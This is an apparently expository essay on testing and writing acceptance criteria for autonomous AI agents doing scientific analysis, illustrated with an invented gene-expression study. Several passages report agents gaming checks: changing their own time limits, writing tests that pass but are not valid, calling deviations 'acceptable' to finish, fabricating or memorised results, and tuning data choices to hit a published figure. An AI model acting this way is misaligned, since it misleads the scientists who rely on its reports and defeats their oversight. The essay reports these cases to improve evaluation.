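# Test design and acceptance criteria for autonomous AI agents in scientific work

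## What does it mean to test an AI agent that does scientific work?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as code, databases or laboratory instruments. Researchers have built agents that do parts of scientific work, and some that attempt nearly all of it. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (Twist, Wu et al., 2026) gives two examples: the AI Scientist, which goes from a research idea to a written paper, and Robin, which generates hypotheses and analyses data for experimental biology. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of the research, but not if a person drives every step.

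The work forms a *scientific workflow*, the chain of steps from a research question through data and analysis to a stated conclusion. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and its *trace* is the recorded sequence of actions, tool calls and intermediate results. Traces can be long. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) gave agents 97 biology data-analysis tasks and measured averages of up to 3.6 hours, 350 tool calls and 110 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task.

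Few people will read all of that for every run. A common substitute is the *spot check*, in which someone inspects a few outputs, usually the convenient ones, and trusts the rest on that basis. Software engineers have long had to judge programs too large to inspect line by line, and have developed methods for doing so. Some of these methods carry over to agents better than others, and how far each does is an open question.

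### The terms, on an invented example

In an invented example, a laboratory grows cells in twelve dishes and treats six of them with a drug. Sequencing produces a table of how many RNA fragments from each of about 20,000 genes were found in each dish, which is a rough measure of how active the gene was. A second table, the sample sheet, records whether each dish got the drug and on which of two days a technician processed it. Each day's batch held three treated and three untreated dishes. The agent receives both tables and one instruction, to report the genes whose activity changed under the drug.

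A *test case* is a task with defined starting conditions and a defined way to judge the outcome. Here it would consist of the two tables, a computer with known software, and a rule for judging the gene list. Several test cases make a *test suite*. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether an outcome is correct. For a calculator, it is the known sum. For the gene agent, it might be a set of genes whose response to the drug is already known from other experiments, if such a set exists.

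An *acceptance criterion* is a condition, set before the run, that the work must meet. For example, the list must come from comparing treated with untreated dishes, and its expected share of false entries must be at most 5 percent. The *grader* is the program, model or person that applies the criteria to a run. *Coverage* is the share of items on a defined list that a test suite has exercised. If the laboratory lists ten data problems that the agent should cope with, such as a missing sample or two swapped labels, and the suite contains four of them, coverage is 40 percent. Even full coverage is worth little if the list is poor.

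Engineers also distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether a thing meets its specification, from *validation*, which is checking whether it is fit for its purpose. Suppose the specification calls for every gene with a statistically significant change, and the agent delivers 3,000 of them, all correctly computed. The list passes verification, but if the laboratory wanted twenty candidates for follow-up experiments, it fails validation, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the specification.

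### Loud and silent failures

Suppose the sample sheet is missing a row. The agent's script finds twelve columns of counts but only eleven descriptions, and stops with an error. This is a *loud* failure, because somebody notices that no gene list has appeared.

Suppose instead that the agent groups the dishes by the wrong column of the sample sheet and compares the first day with the second. The script finishes and produces a tidy plot and a list of 400 genes with p-values. Many of the genes are ones that a biologist would recognise, because cells react to handling. But each day held as many treated as untreated dishes, so the drug's effect largely cancels out, and the list reflects differences in handling between the two days. Twist and colleagues call a failure *silent* when the workflow completes successfully but the procedure, the evidence or the claim is wrong.

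Silent failures can also start in the tools. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines these failures by three conditions: the tool call appears to succeed, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the shortfall. A gene database would meet all three if it translated only the first 500 of 20,000 identifiers and returned them without a warning.

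The available evidence suggests that agents working on real data of this kind fail silently far more often than loudly. The best of the twelve models that Shaked and Nagisetty tested had a mean score of 0.57 out of 1 when it got no feedback on its answers. They had a language model label the failed attempts by cause. Stopping without an answer made up 13 percent of the labels for Grok 4.3 and at most 5 percent for every other model. The most common fault was submitting far too many or far too few results. Other categories include confused sample identities and wrongly chosen comparisons, which is the mistake in the invented example. Nobody checked the labels against human judgement. The answer keys also come from published papers, so some of the "failures" may be analyses that another biologist would defend.

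*EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark on the chemical marks and packaging of DNA, supports the same conclusion with a smaller sample. A manual review of 25 evaluations found wrong statistics, misapplied thresholds and wrong units. These errors were often small in the code, but they determined whether the final answer matched the data.

### What separates agents from ordinary programs

A conventional program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, using a method its programmer chose, and for many programs somebody knows what the output should be. A tester can't rely on any of this with a scientific agent.

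In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave all agents working on the same dataset the same hypothesis and estimand, meaning the exact quantity to estimate. They collected 4,946 runs across three datasets and four language models, and a separate model rejected about a third for methodological faults. In the remaining runs on a question about television news and political views, agents disagreed even on the direction of the effect. The disagreement came from ordinary decisions such as which background variables to include and how to pool survey years. Agents whose prompts pushed them to find support for the hypothesis also reported support more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points, than agents told that it was implausible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a similar shift in biology and other fields for agents assigned opposing prior beliefs.

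Most of this variation does not seem to come from randomness in the model. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data on one stock-market fund and six hypotheses to test. On the hypothesis about trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percent a year. Gao and Xiao then grouped the agents by whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares, both of which are defensible, and the spread within each group fell to at most 0.25 percent. Much of the variation was also between the two models they used, each of which consistently tended toward certain choices.

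An agent can give consistent results and still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake in every run. Shaked and Nagisetty found that scores varied little over three runs of the same task, perhaps because their tasks prescribe much of the method (the published example gives the cut-offs and the ranking formula). In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models that ranked genes gave nearly identical answers over ten runs but could still disagree with DESeq2, a standard statistical program for count data.

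A test with a single expected value may reject sound work that used another defensible method, while a test that only compares one run with the next will miss any mistake that both runs share. The correct answer may also be unknown, since finding it is often the reason for doing the research, and the tester then lacks the usual oracle.

### From question to claim

If the final output is such a poor guide, the steps before it need checking too. Twist and colleagues divide the path from question to conclusion into six stages, which they call the Scientific Assurance Chain, and give one documented failure for each.

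| Stage | In the gene example | Failure cited by Twist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Which genes respond to the drug? | Google's AI co-scientist produced plausible hypotheses that did not always address the question |
| Experimental design | Treated against untreated dishes, a statistical test, a cut-off | An agent matched a target accuracy of about 0.89 on a different evaluation subset |
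| Implementation | The script that makes the comparison | Agents rebuilt experiments with invalid operations in the code |
| Execution | The script at work on particular files and a particular computer | Agents in the AI Scientist relaunched scripts and changed their own time limits |
| Evidence | The table of genes, effect sizes and p-values | Models made substantial errors when reading numbers off scientific figures |
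| Claim | "The drug activates these genes" | Agents in particle physics gave explanations that contradicted their own numbers |

Each step from one stage to the next creates an "assurance obligation", meaning that the assumptions, constraints and data origins that mattered before the step must still hold after it. For instance, if the scientist asked for a control, the agent's procedure must include it.

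Correctness at one stage does not show that the other stages are correct, because each check takes the stage before it as given. In the earlier example, the agent compared the two days instead of the treated and untreated dishes. If its plan called for the right comparison and the script picked the wrong column, a reader who checks the script against the plan will find the error. But if the plan called for comparing "the two groups" and defined the groups by day, the script matches the plan, runs correctly, and produces an accurate table of genes for that comparison. Every check from implementation onwards passes. The mistake can be caught only by checking the design against the intent, so a tester who looks only at code and output will miss it.

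A good result also doesn't show that the procedure was good. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 85 published claims. In the 0.89 case, which comes from this study, the agent recovered the reported number almost exactly, but from a different part of the data than the claim concerned. A grader that only compares numbers would have accepted the result.

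Checks of this kind require the trace, which is the full record of a run. Bertran and colleagues found in pilot runs that some agents wrote confident reports of results they had made up, and that others recited published findings from memory without analysing the data. They therefore had a screening model read each trace to check whether the reported figures matched what the code had computed. Outsiders often can't make this check. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent came with released code, but only 38 percent came with the traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

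Twist and colleagues propose the chain in a vision paper. They chose the six cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common such failures are, so a tester can use the chain to decide where to look but not how to divide the effort. Huang and colleagues counted failures in a narrower task, reproducing known results. Across five agent set-ups, between 41 and 66 percent of runs left the procedure incomplete and between 19 and 32 percent departed from the required method. The best set-up succeeded on 53 percent of the claims. The failure labels came from a language model whose agreement with experts on the type of failure was only moderate, and the proportions may differ for research with no published answer to aim at.

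### Five weaknesses of evaluation

*Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows* (Britton, Cappello and colleagues), a draft guide from the US Department of Energy first released in May 2026, lists five weaknesses that recur when scientific teams evaluate agents. The guide draws on about 143 responses from across the department. Britton and colleagues drafted large portions of it with generative AI and are still reviewing them for accuracy. They also do not count how often each weakness occurs. For both reasons, the list is best read as a set of questions to ask about any evaluation.

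First, a test may have limited coverage, meaning that its cases leave out the situations in which the agent fails. If every test table for the gene agent has treated and untreated dishes on both days, nobody learns what the agent does when all the treated dishes fall on the first day and the drug's effect can't be separated from the day's. Second, the criteria may be inaccurate or inexact, so that the test measures the wrong thing or measures it too crudely. A grader might count how many genes on the agent's list also appear on a reference list but ignore whether each went up or down, which could be what the laboratory most needs to know.

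Multiple objectives are a problem because they conflict. A longer gene list misses fewer real changes but contains more false ones, and speed and cost add further trade-offs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for reporting such qualities separately because a single score conceals the trade-offs. Implementation costs are mainly experts' time. People who can judge a gene list properly have other work to do, and Britton and colleagues warn that teams with a very labour-intensive evaluation gradually stop doing it as rigorously as they intended. The last weakness is delayed rewards. It may take months at the bench to learn whether the agent picked useful genes, and by then the laboratory has probably replaced the agent.

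Britton and colleagues observe that small pilots and a few expert anecdotes may suggest promise without settling any of these matters. A demonstration runs on a chosen case, perhaps one picked because it works, so it gives little evidence of coverage. The audience has no criterion set in advance and decides what counts as good after seeing the output. A favourable impression also doesn't separate accuracy from speed and polish. Nor does a demonstration reduce the cost of evaluation, because the expert's opinion applies only to the output shown and the next version of the agent needs a new one. The demonstration also ends long before any bench results come in.

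A failed demonstration is more informative than a successful one, because it proves that the agent can produce a bad gene list. One good list doesn't show how often the agent produces bad ones, and how much several good lists can show depends on how many there are and who chose them. This also assumes that the expert can tell a good list from a bad one by looking. A biologist shown the 400 genes from the comparison of the two days might well approve the list after recognising a dozen familiar stress genes.

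## How are acceptance criteria written before the agent runs?

Writing the acceptance criteria before the run stops a biologist from approving a gene list because some of the names look familiar, but it requires someone to decide what a good result is before seeing any results.

### From a need to a measurable condition

Acceptance criteria naturally start with whoever will use the result. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) bases its criteria on whether a scientist in the field would trust the agent's solution and use it in place of their own. In the gene example, the user is a biologist with enough bench time to follow up twenty genes. Each false lead takes up about a week of her time. She needs to know whether a gene's activity went up or down, and her bench methods can't detect small changes.

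Each of these needs has to become a criterion that a grader can check. "Few false leads" becomes "an expected false share of at most 5 percent", and "large enough to detect" becomes "a change of more than 1.5-fold". "Twenty genes" becomes "at most twenty genes", because an agent that must deliver exactly twenty will pad the list if only seven qualify.

Writing acceptance criteria tends to reveal decisions that nobody had noticed. For example, if 300 genes qualify and the biologist wants only twenty, she needs to specify how to choose them, or the agent will decide for her. Picking the largest estimated changes would favour genes with very few RNA fragments, whose estimates are noisy, so she may prefer the twenty with the strongest statistical evidence.

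She also has to separate hard constraints from quantities to optimise. A run that breaks a hard constraint, such as the requirement to compare treated with untreated dishes, fails however good the rest of it is. The number of truly responding genes the agent finds is a quantity to optimise, since more is better and no particular number marks success.

Then come the tolerances. The neuroscience study used two pass rules. Where labelled correct answers existed, the agent passed if

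score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist),

where ε is the tolerance and both scores measure agreement with the labels. If the scientist scores 0.90 and ε is 0.05, for example, the agent needs at least 0.855. Where no labels existed, every output of the agent had to lie within ε of the scientist's output. That rule treats the scientist's solution as the truth, so an agent that improves on it can fail.

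The results were robust to reasonable changes to ε, but someone still has to choose its value. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* proposes measuring how far two experts differ on the same task and using that as the threshold. This is better justified than a round number, though it requires a second expert's time.

The criteria should also describe the data. Britton and colleagues recommend *data contracts*, which specify the required fields, the units, the meaning of each label and the relations between records. In a power-grid project they describe, a bug in the data loader gave one target quantity the label of another. A program can run without errors on mislabelled data, so only checking the labels against their intended meaning will reveal the mistake.

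Acceptance criteria also specify which data the agent may not see. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark where agents improve machine-learning models for scientific problems, the agents can measure their progress on validation data as they work. The test data stay hidden until the end, when the benchmark uses them to score each agent once. An agent that has only adapted its model to quirks of the validation data will do worse on the test data. A laboratory could similarly use some of its old experiments to refine the gene agent's instructions and keep the others for the final test.

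Finally, all of this has to be fixed before anyone sees results, and the grading program has to match the written text. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between people's personal AI agents, had a registered plan that ruled out hypothesis tests if certain preliminary conditions failed, including a limit on the number of calls. The frozen scoring program checked only some of these conditions. It recorded a pass and computed every test, and the transcripts later revealed that the call limit had been exceeded. The study declared the deviation and reported its results as exploratory. A tester can avoid this mismatch by finding the line of the grader that checks each written criterion.

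### When the aims conflict

Suppose the laboratory tests five versions of the gene agent on tables in which it has planted known changes, so that it can count hits and errors. The numbers here are invented.

| Version | Real changes found (%) | False entries in the list (%) | Found minus false | Found minus twice false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3 | 57 | 54 |
| B | 80 | 5 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 83 | 8 | 75 | 67 |
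| D | 90 | 12 | 78 | 66 |
| E | 75 | 9 | 66 | 57 |

One way to choose is to set thresholds on all aims but one and then optimise the last one. With a limit of 5 percent on false entries, A and B qualify, and B wins because it finds more changes. The rule is easy to state in advance, but the verdict doesn't show near misses. A version with 5.1 percent false entries that found 95 percent of the changes would lose to B, and the verdict would not mention it. A also gets no credit for staying well below the limit.

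Another way is a *weighted sum*, which combines the aims into a single score, the share found minus *w* times the share of false entries. D wins if *w* is 1, and B wins if *w* is 2. The winner therefore depends on *w*, and few laboratories could say how many missed genes they would accept to avoid one false one. The score also lets strength in one aim make up for weakness in another, so D wins in the fourth column even though it has more than twice as many false entries as the biologist can accept.

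Another, less obvious flaw of a weighted sum is that version C can't win at any weight. C beats B only if 83 − 8*w* > 80 − 5*w*, which requires *w* < 1, and beats D only if 83 − 8*w* > 90 − 12*w*, which requires *w* > 1.75. Yet C is the best choice for a laboratory that can tolerate 8 percent false entries, and a threshold of 8 percent would select it.

The *Pareto front* uses no weights. It is the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. A, B, C and D are on the front, but E is not, because B finds more real changes with fewer false entries. The front shows the trade-offs but does not select an option, so someone must still choose after seeing the results. It also excludes fewer options as the number of aims grows. If cost is added as an aim and E is the cheapest version, E joins the front.

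Thresholds plus one main objective seem the best default for accepting or rejecting work, provided that the separate figures appear next to the verdict. Some studies use thresholds alone. The trial in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) had 27 unweighted criteria, frozen before data collection, and passing one could not make up for failing another. All of them had to pass at each of two stages and under two ways of processing the data, for a total of 108 evaluations. Only 19 passed, and the verdict at both stages was "not supported". A separate set of 13 validity checks per stage kept a botched execution from counting as evidence against the hypothesis.

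A rule that requires work to pass every criterion gets stricter with each one added. If a sound piece of work had a 99 percent chance of passing each of 108 independent evaluations, it would pass all of them only about a third of the time. The rule could therefore reject sound work over a single chance failure, though chance could hardly explain 89 failures.

### Eight projects with something to compare against

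The most detailed account of such criteria in use comes from software rewriting. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues on eight projects in which coding agents repaired, sped up or rewrote scientific programs, mostly for genomics. Most of these projects could use an older program's output as the reference, an advantage that new research lacks.

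The report is better evidence of which criteria people found useful than of how often agents succeed. Li and colleagues gathered the cases after the work was finished and call them a selected view of current practice. The teams described their own projects and supplied their own results, and nobody independently reproduced all the numbers. Authors from OpenAI, which sells a coding agent, wrote or co-wrote three of the eight cases.

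HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing reads (the short stretches of sequence that a machine produces), had the strictest criterion. The agent could change the code in any way as long as the output stayed identical byte for byte, and it cut the running time by 31 percent over four workloads. Checking this criterion takes no biological judgement because a computer only has to compare two files. HI.SIM was also the only project in which the agent built its own checks and worked with essentially no human help after the first prompt, probably partly because the criterion was so simple. However, requiring byte-identical output preserves any mistakes in the old output and rules out improvements to it.

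Requiring byte-identical output is too strict when a program moves to a different numerical library. MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments a cell will display to the immune system, and two agents moved it from one neural-network library to another, changing nearly 10,000 lines of code. The team compared old and new predictions on 315 combinations of immune-gene variant and protein fragment, and required small absolute and relative differences in every predicted quantity. It makes sense to require both, because a relative limit becomes impossibly strict for values near zero, while an absolute limit can let a small value double unnoticed. The new code also had to load the released model weights, so the comparison didn't depend on retraining. Many of the discrepancies the team had to remove came from different default settings in networks that looked the same. The case study describes the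 tolerance only as "very small", without a figure, so others can't apply it.

rustar-aligner is a rewrite of STAR, a widely used program that finds where in the genome each RNA read came from. The team ran both programs on 10,000 yeast reads and compared five properties of each result, among them the position and the confidence score. The programs agreed on 99.815 percent for single reads and 99.883 percent for paired reads. These figures leave out ties: when a read fits several places equally well, STAR marks one of them as the main match at random, and no rewrite can be expected to agree with a coin toss. An exclusion like this needs a narrow definition, because it is also a convenient place to lose real disagreements. The team reports the two percentages as the agreement it reached and names no threshold set beforehand.

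Other faults appeared when the team put rustar-aligner into a standard RNA-sequencing pipeline. An offset of 33 in one field had doubled the reported average quality of the reads. Some missing fields degraded a later program's estimates of gene activity, the kind of numbers the gene agent depends on. None of these faults affected the five properties, so even 100 percent agreement would have missed them. The biologist would have cared about the estimates of gene activity, which is a reason to choose the quantities to compare based on what the user needs rather than whatever the program prints first.

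The criterion for hifiasm, which assembles genomes from long reads, had a stricter threshold but was a weaker test. The author considered byte-identical output too rigorous and a full evaluation of assembly quality too complex, so he used a proxy, the order in which reads appear in the assembly, and required 100 percent agreement with the unmodified program to within 10⁻¹². Two assemblies can agree perfectly on read order and still differ in other ways. On human data, the two versions' counts of overlapping reads differed by 43 out of 10.77 million, a difference that is almost certainly harmless but that the proxy could not detect.

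The same project shows why acceptance criteria should name the test data. Some of the agent's early proposals would have cut the number of error-correction rounds or fixed the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset. The author therefore judged candidates on a larger, held-out synthetic dataset. The best candidate reduced running time by 25.1 percent on that dataset and by 14.7 percent on real human reads.

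Programs that draw random samples can't match a reference output draw for draw. For bayesm, a package of statistical models used in marketing, the team instead compared estimated population means and counted any difference above 0.25 posterior standard deviations (a measure of the model's uncertainty) as a failure. The largest difference in the main comparison was 0.237, so that run would have failed under a limit of 0.2. The case study doesn't explain the choice of 0.25. Comparing means also failed to reveal defects in two later extensions of the package.

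In seven of the eight projects, people still judged whether the work was finished, and they had good reason to. RustQC combines fifteen quality-control tools in one program. Its developer found that the agent nearly always knew about small deviations from the original output but declared them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" to finish. The first version took days, and removing the deviations took another month. For a compression library called svb, the agent wrote tests that passed but weren't valid, and only reading the code exposed the shortcuts. For a plotting library called kuva, it approved plots with overlapping labels or a wrong axis, and the developer ended up checking more than 900 plots by eye. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary published under the same title, also reports that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors.

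An agent's claim that it has met the criteria is therefore poor evidence that it has. The RustQC case also suggests that an agent should not be allowed to widen a tolerance, because the agent there misjudged what was acceptable. The HI.SIM agent may have been able to check itself safely because its criterion, byte-identical output, required no interpretation.

### The right number from the wrong procedure

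All these criteria concern output. They suit a rewrite, where the new program should produce the same output as the old one from the same input. But an agent doing research can get the expected number by a method that makes the number meaningless.

The best-documented case is AutoMat, the materials-science benchmark of Huang and colleagues. Specialists drew its claims from ten papers, with information from the original authors, and wrote a step-by-step procedure for each claim. The agent never saw these procedures. It received the claim, the paper and sometimes code or data, and had up to 72 hours to reproduce the result. A second language model then compared the trace and files with the procedure and gave a score from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success.

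Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 53 percent, and Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 23 percent. Agents succeeded on 37 to 71 percent of claims when they were given the essential code, models or data. When they had to rebuild the workflow largely from the paper's text, every set-up except Claude Code with Opus 4.6 failed almost every time. Newer models may well do better, but the case that matters here is a grading problem, which a stronger model doesn't fix.

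In the 0.89 case, the claim was that a model for predicting the structure of metal alloys is about 89 percent accurate on test samples with temperatures between 1250 and 1450. To check it, the agent had to identify the temperature column in the data. The reference procedure uses the last column, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and selects the samples between 0.384 and 0.576. The agent searched 35 columns and settled on number 18. It then tried several ranges, such as 0.35 to 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.55, and kept the combination whose accuracy, 0.8894, came closest to the published figure. Because the agent selected the samples to produce that number, the match is almost no evidence of whether the claim is true.

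AutoMat's grader was given the correct procedure and identified the fault in the run, but still passed it. It gave the run 3 for method, 2 for scientific rigour, 5 for execution, 5 for accuracy of the result and 4 for completeness. The overall score was 4, "mostly reproduced", because the high scores outweighed the low ones, much as they would in a weighted sum. If a pass had required at least 4 for method, the run would have failed.

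Twist and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset and the experimental controls should be written as checkable constraints. Here, the criteria would name the temperature column, the conversion and the range, and would forbid the agent from choosing any of them based on the resulting accuracy. A grader can verify that the agent obeyed this prohibition only from the trace.

The gene example needs the same treatment for a more basic reason. The 5 percent limit on the expected share of false entries is a property of the procedure that produced the list, so nobody can verify it by looking at the twenty genes. It holds only if the agent made the right comparison, used a suitable test and didn't choose among several analyses after seeing their results.

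### The criteria for the gene agent

A vague version might read: "Find the genes affected by the drug. Use appropriate statistics, check the data and report the results clearly." The run that compared the two days instead of the two treatments could pass these criteria because it used a real statistical test and produced a tidy report. A grader would have to decide after the run whether the statistics were "appropriate".

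*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a better approach, used in a platform for analysing brain images. Before each run, a written contract sets out the question, the permitted analyses, the budget, the expected files, the rules that block acceptance, and the conditions for stopping and for handing the work to a person. A contract for the gene agent could look like this.

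| Part | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Result | At most twenty genes, each marked as up or down and ranked by strength of evidence. Each passes a test for a change of more than 1.5-fold, with an expected share of false entries of at most 5 percent. An empty list is acceptable. |
| Method | Compare treated with untreated dishes and include the processing day in the model. Use DESeq2, edgeR or limma-voom (three standard programs). Correct for the number of genes tested. |
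| Data handling | Match counts to the sample sheet by dish name, never by order. Confirm twelve unique names, whole-number counts and exactly two treatments. Drop a dish only if it has fewer than 5 million fragments. Translate every gene identifier or list it as untranslated. |
| Reporting | Deliver the full table of tested genes, the script and the software versions. List every dropped dish and every analysis tried. Each number in the text must appear in an output file. |
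| Not allowed | Changing the input files, the thresholds or the time limit. Looking up published results for this drug. Choosing between programs after seeing their gene lists. Reporting numbers that the script did not compute. |
| When to decline | Give no gene list, and name the obstacle, if all treated dishes fall on one day and all untreated dishes on the other, if fewer than three dishes remain in either group, or if the dish names do not match. After three failed attempts at any step, stop and ask a person. |

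The comparison of the two days now fails because of its method. The grader can establish this without judging the gene list, by checking in the script which column of the sample sheet the test used. Some of the numbers, such as 5 million fragments, are debatable, but the laboratory can debate them before the run, when nobody knows which choice would keep a favoured gene in the results.

Every line in the table is a hard constraint. The table omits the quantity to optimise, the share of truly responding genes that the agent finds, because nobody can measure it on a new experiment. It should be measured in tests with planted changes, like the invented comparison of the five versions.

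The last row is easy to leave out. One of the projects in the field report built HelixForge, a program that inserts artificial mutations into real sequencing data. Its developers found that agents tended to bypass difficult cases unless the specification mentioned them. Early versions did not fully handle overlapping edits, and the resulting genomes looked plausible but were wrong. The developers then required the program to stop with a clear error whenever it could not make an edit safely. For the gene agent, the grader must also distinguish an empty list, which means that the agent made the comparison and no gene qualified, from declining, which means that these data can't answer the question. If both count as failures, the criteria reward an agent for listing genes whatever the data look like.

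### Do strict criteria reject sound work?

Sometimes they do. A contract that allowed only DESeq2 would reject an equally good analysis in edgeR.

AutoMat roughly indicates how often this happens. To check the automatic grader, Huang and colleagues had experts score 40 runs independently. The experts gave more credit for partial reproductions because they knew how hard the work was, while the language model applied the written scale more strictly. The experts gave 15 runs a passing score of 4 or higher. The model failed two of those 15 and passed none that the experts had failed. That is a modest error, though the sample is small and each expert was judging attempts to reproduce their own study. The 0.89 case shows that the same grader could also be too lenient.

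Acceptance criteria often leave the method open. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark on measurements of gene activity in single cells, follows the rule "specify what, not how". Most of its tasks state only the scientific goal and the output format, and their tolerances are wide enough to accept the variation that reasonable methods produce. Tasks that name a method can have tighter tolerances. The designers also remove stored results that would reveal the answer.

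I think this is compatible with the lesson of AutoMat, where freedom of method was the problem, if the contract separates choices that define the question from those that only help answer it. The contract should fix which dishes to compare or which temperature range to use, because these choices determine what the final number means. The choice among three well-tested statistical programs doesn't change that meaning, so the contract can leave it open as long as the agent chooses before seeing the lists.

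No list of permitted methods will be complete, so there should be a way to appeal. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended scientific analysis, experts review any method outside the approved alternatives. If they accept it, it is added to the specification before rescoring. For the gene agent, the expert should judge the method without seeing the genes it produced. Otherwise, the appeal becomes another way to choose the criterion after seeing the result. If the expert accepts the method, the laboratory should also regrade earlier runs that failed for using it.

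How strict the criteria should be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the contract wrongly rejects a good gene list, the laboratory loses another run or an hour of an expert's time. If it wrongly accepts a bad one, the biologist may spend twenty weeks on genes that never responded to the drug. If follow-up is quick, for instance because a robot can test 500 genes overnight, a limit of 20 percent false entries might serve her better than 5 percent. In exploratory work, the laboratory may be unable to define a good result beforehand, but it can still set rules on data handling, reporting and forbidden actions.

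## How are test cases chosen, and when are there enough of them?

A contract like the one for the gene agent lets a grader judge a single run, but somebody still has to choose the agent's test data, and nobody can try everything. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. It has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, while most budgets allow a few hundred tests. A laboratory that chose by convenience would try the agent on its last few experiments, which probably all look alike.

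### Classes and boundaries

An *equivalence class* is a set of inputs that the tester expects the agent to handle in the same way, so one member can represent the rest. The contract creates two classes for the number of dishes. The agent should analyse the data if each group has at least three usable dishes, and decline otherwise. The tester may want to split the upper class further, because three dishes give the statistical programs much less data than twelve.

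A tester can often read an ordinary program's code and confirm that it treats seven dishes and eight dishes alike, but nobody can confirm this by reading a language model. The classes of test cases for an agent are therefore guesses, so it is worth running two or three cases from each important class.

Mistakes often occur at the edge of a class, for instance where a script has "more than three" instead of "at least three". Testers therefore add *boundary values*, which lie just on either side of an edge. For the gene agent, these include groups of two and of three dishes, a dish with 4,999,999 fragments and one with 5,000,000, and tables in which 20 or 21 genes qualify. The 1.5-fold limit can't be tested as cleanly because the agent has only noisy estimates of each gene's change, so a gene with a true change of 1.6-fold will pass in some tables and fail in others.

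The processing days have a boundary too. Under the contract, the agent must decline if all treated dishes fall on one day and all untreated dishes on the other. If one of the six treated dishes moves to the second day, the condition no longer applies and the agent may deliver a list. But only the second day now has both kinds of dish, so the whole comparison depends on a single treated dish. Few biologists would trust that list, so the laboratory should rewrite the condition before testing anything.

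### Nine cases instead of 144

Some mistakes appear only when two conditions occur together. Suppose the laboratory wants to vary six factors:

- dishes per group: 3, 6 or 12
- processing days: one day for all dishes, two balanced days (each with as many treated as untreated dishes), or two days confounded with the treatment (all treated dishes on one, all untreated on the other)
- order of the sample sheet: the same as in the count table, or shuffled
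- weak dish: none, or one treated dish with only 4 million fragments
- gene identifiers: all current, or some outdated
- real changes: planted in some genes, or absent

The full product has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 cases. A *pairwise* suite is much smaller, because it requires only that every level of each factor appear at least once with every level of each other factor. The first two factors alone have nine combinations, and a case can contain only one of them, so no pairwise suite for these factors can have fewer than nine cases. Nine are enough:

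| Case | Dishes per group | Processing days | Sheet order | Weak dish | Identifiers | Real changes | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | one | shuffled | yes | current | planted | decline |
| 2 | 3 | balanced | shuffled | no | outdated | none | empty list |
| 3 | 3 | confounded | same | no | outdated | planted | decline |
| 4 | 6 | one | same | yes | outdated | none | empty list |
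| 5 | 6 | balanced | shuffled | no | current | planted | gene list |
| 6 | 6 | confounded | same | no | current | planted | decline |
| 7 | 12 | one | same | no | current | planted | gene list |
| 8 | 12 | balanced | same | yes | outdated | planted | gene list |
| 9 | 12 | confounded | shuffled | yes | current | none | decline |

A reader can check the table by taking two columns at a time and looking for every combination of their values. For sheet order and weak dish, case 1 has a shuffled sheet with a weak dish, case 2 a shuffled sheet without one, case 3 the same order without one, and case 4 the same order with one. The six factors form 15 pairs of columns with 81 combinations in total, all of which appear in the table.

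People tend to miss tests like Case 1. Three dishes per group are enough for an analysis, and an agent with six dishes per group can drop a weak one. But when there are only three per group and one treated dish is weak, only two usable treated dishes remain, so the agent must decline. A tester who started from an ordinary table of six dishes and changed one factor at a time would never reach this case.

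In cases 3, 6 and 9, no analysis can separate the drug's effect from the day's, so the agent must decline and explain why. DESeq2 offers some protection, because it stops with an error when the model contains both treatment and day. But the agent can remove the error by deleting day from the model, and it then gets a tidy list with no sign of the problem. The grader should also check the agent's stated reason, since the agent may have delivered no list only because its script crashed. Case 6 is otherwise ordinary, so a failure there points to the confounding.

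Cases 2 and 4 need some tolerance. When no gene responds to the drug, every entry in a list is false. A 5 percent limit on the expected false share then allows the agent to list genes in at most one run in twenty, on average. So a single non-empty list doesn't prove that the agent broke the contract.

Filling in the last column also exposes gaps in the contract. The contract requires the agent to confirm twelve dish names, which is wrong for any table with 3 or 12 dishes per group. It requires the agent to include the processing day in the model, which is impossible if there was only one day. It allows the agent to drop a weak dish but doesn't require it, so case 1 has no right outcome until the laboratory decides whether the agent must drop the dish. The table here treats dropping it as required.

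Four of the suite's nine cases end with the agent declining, so they show little about how it would have handled the rest of the analysis. Testers call this *masking*. The other five cases omit ten pairs that could occur in a full analysis. One of them is a shuffled sheet with a weak dish. An agent might note that the fourth dish is weak, sort the sheet into the right order, and then delete whichever dish is now fourth.

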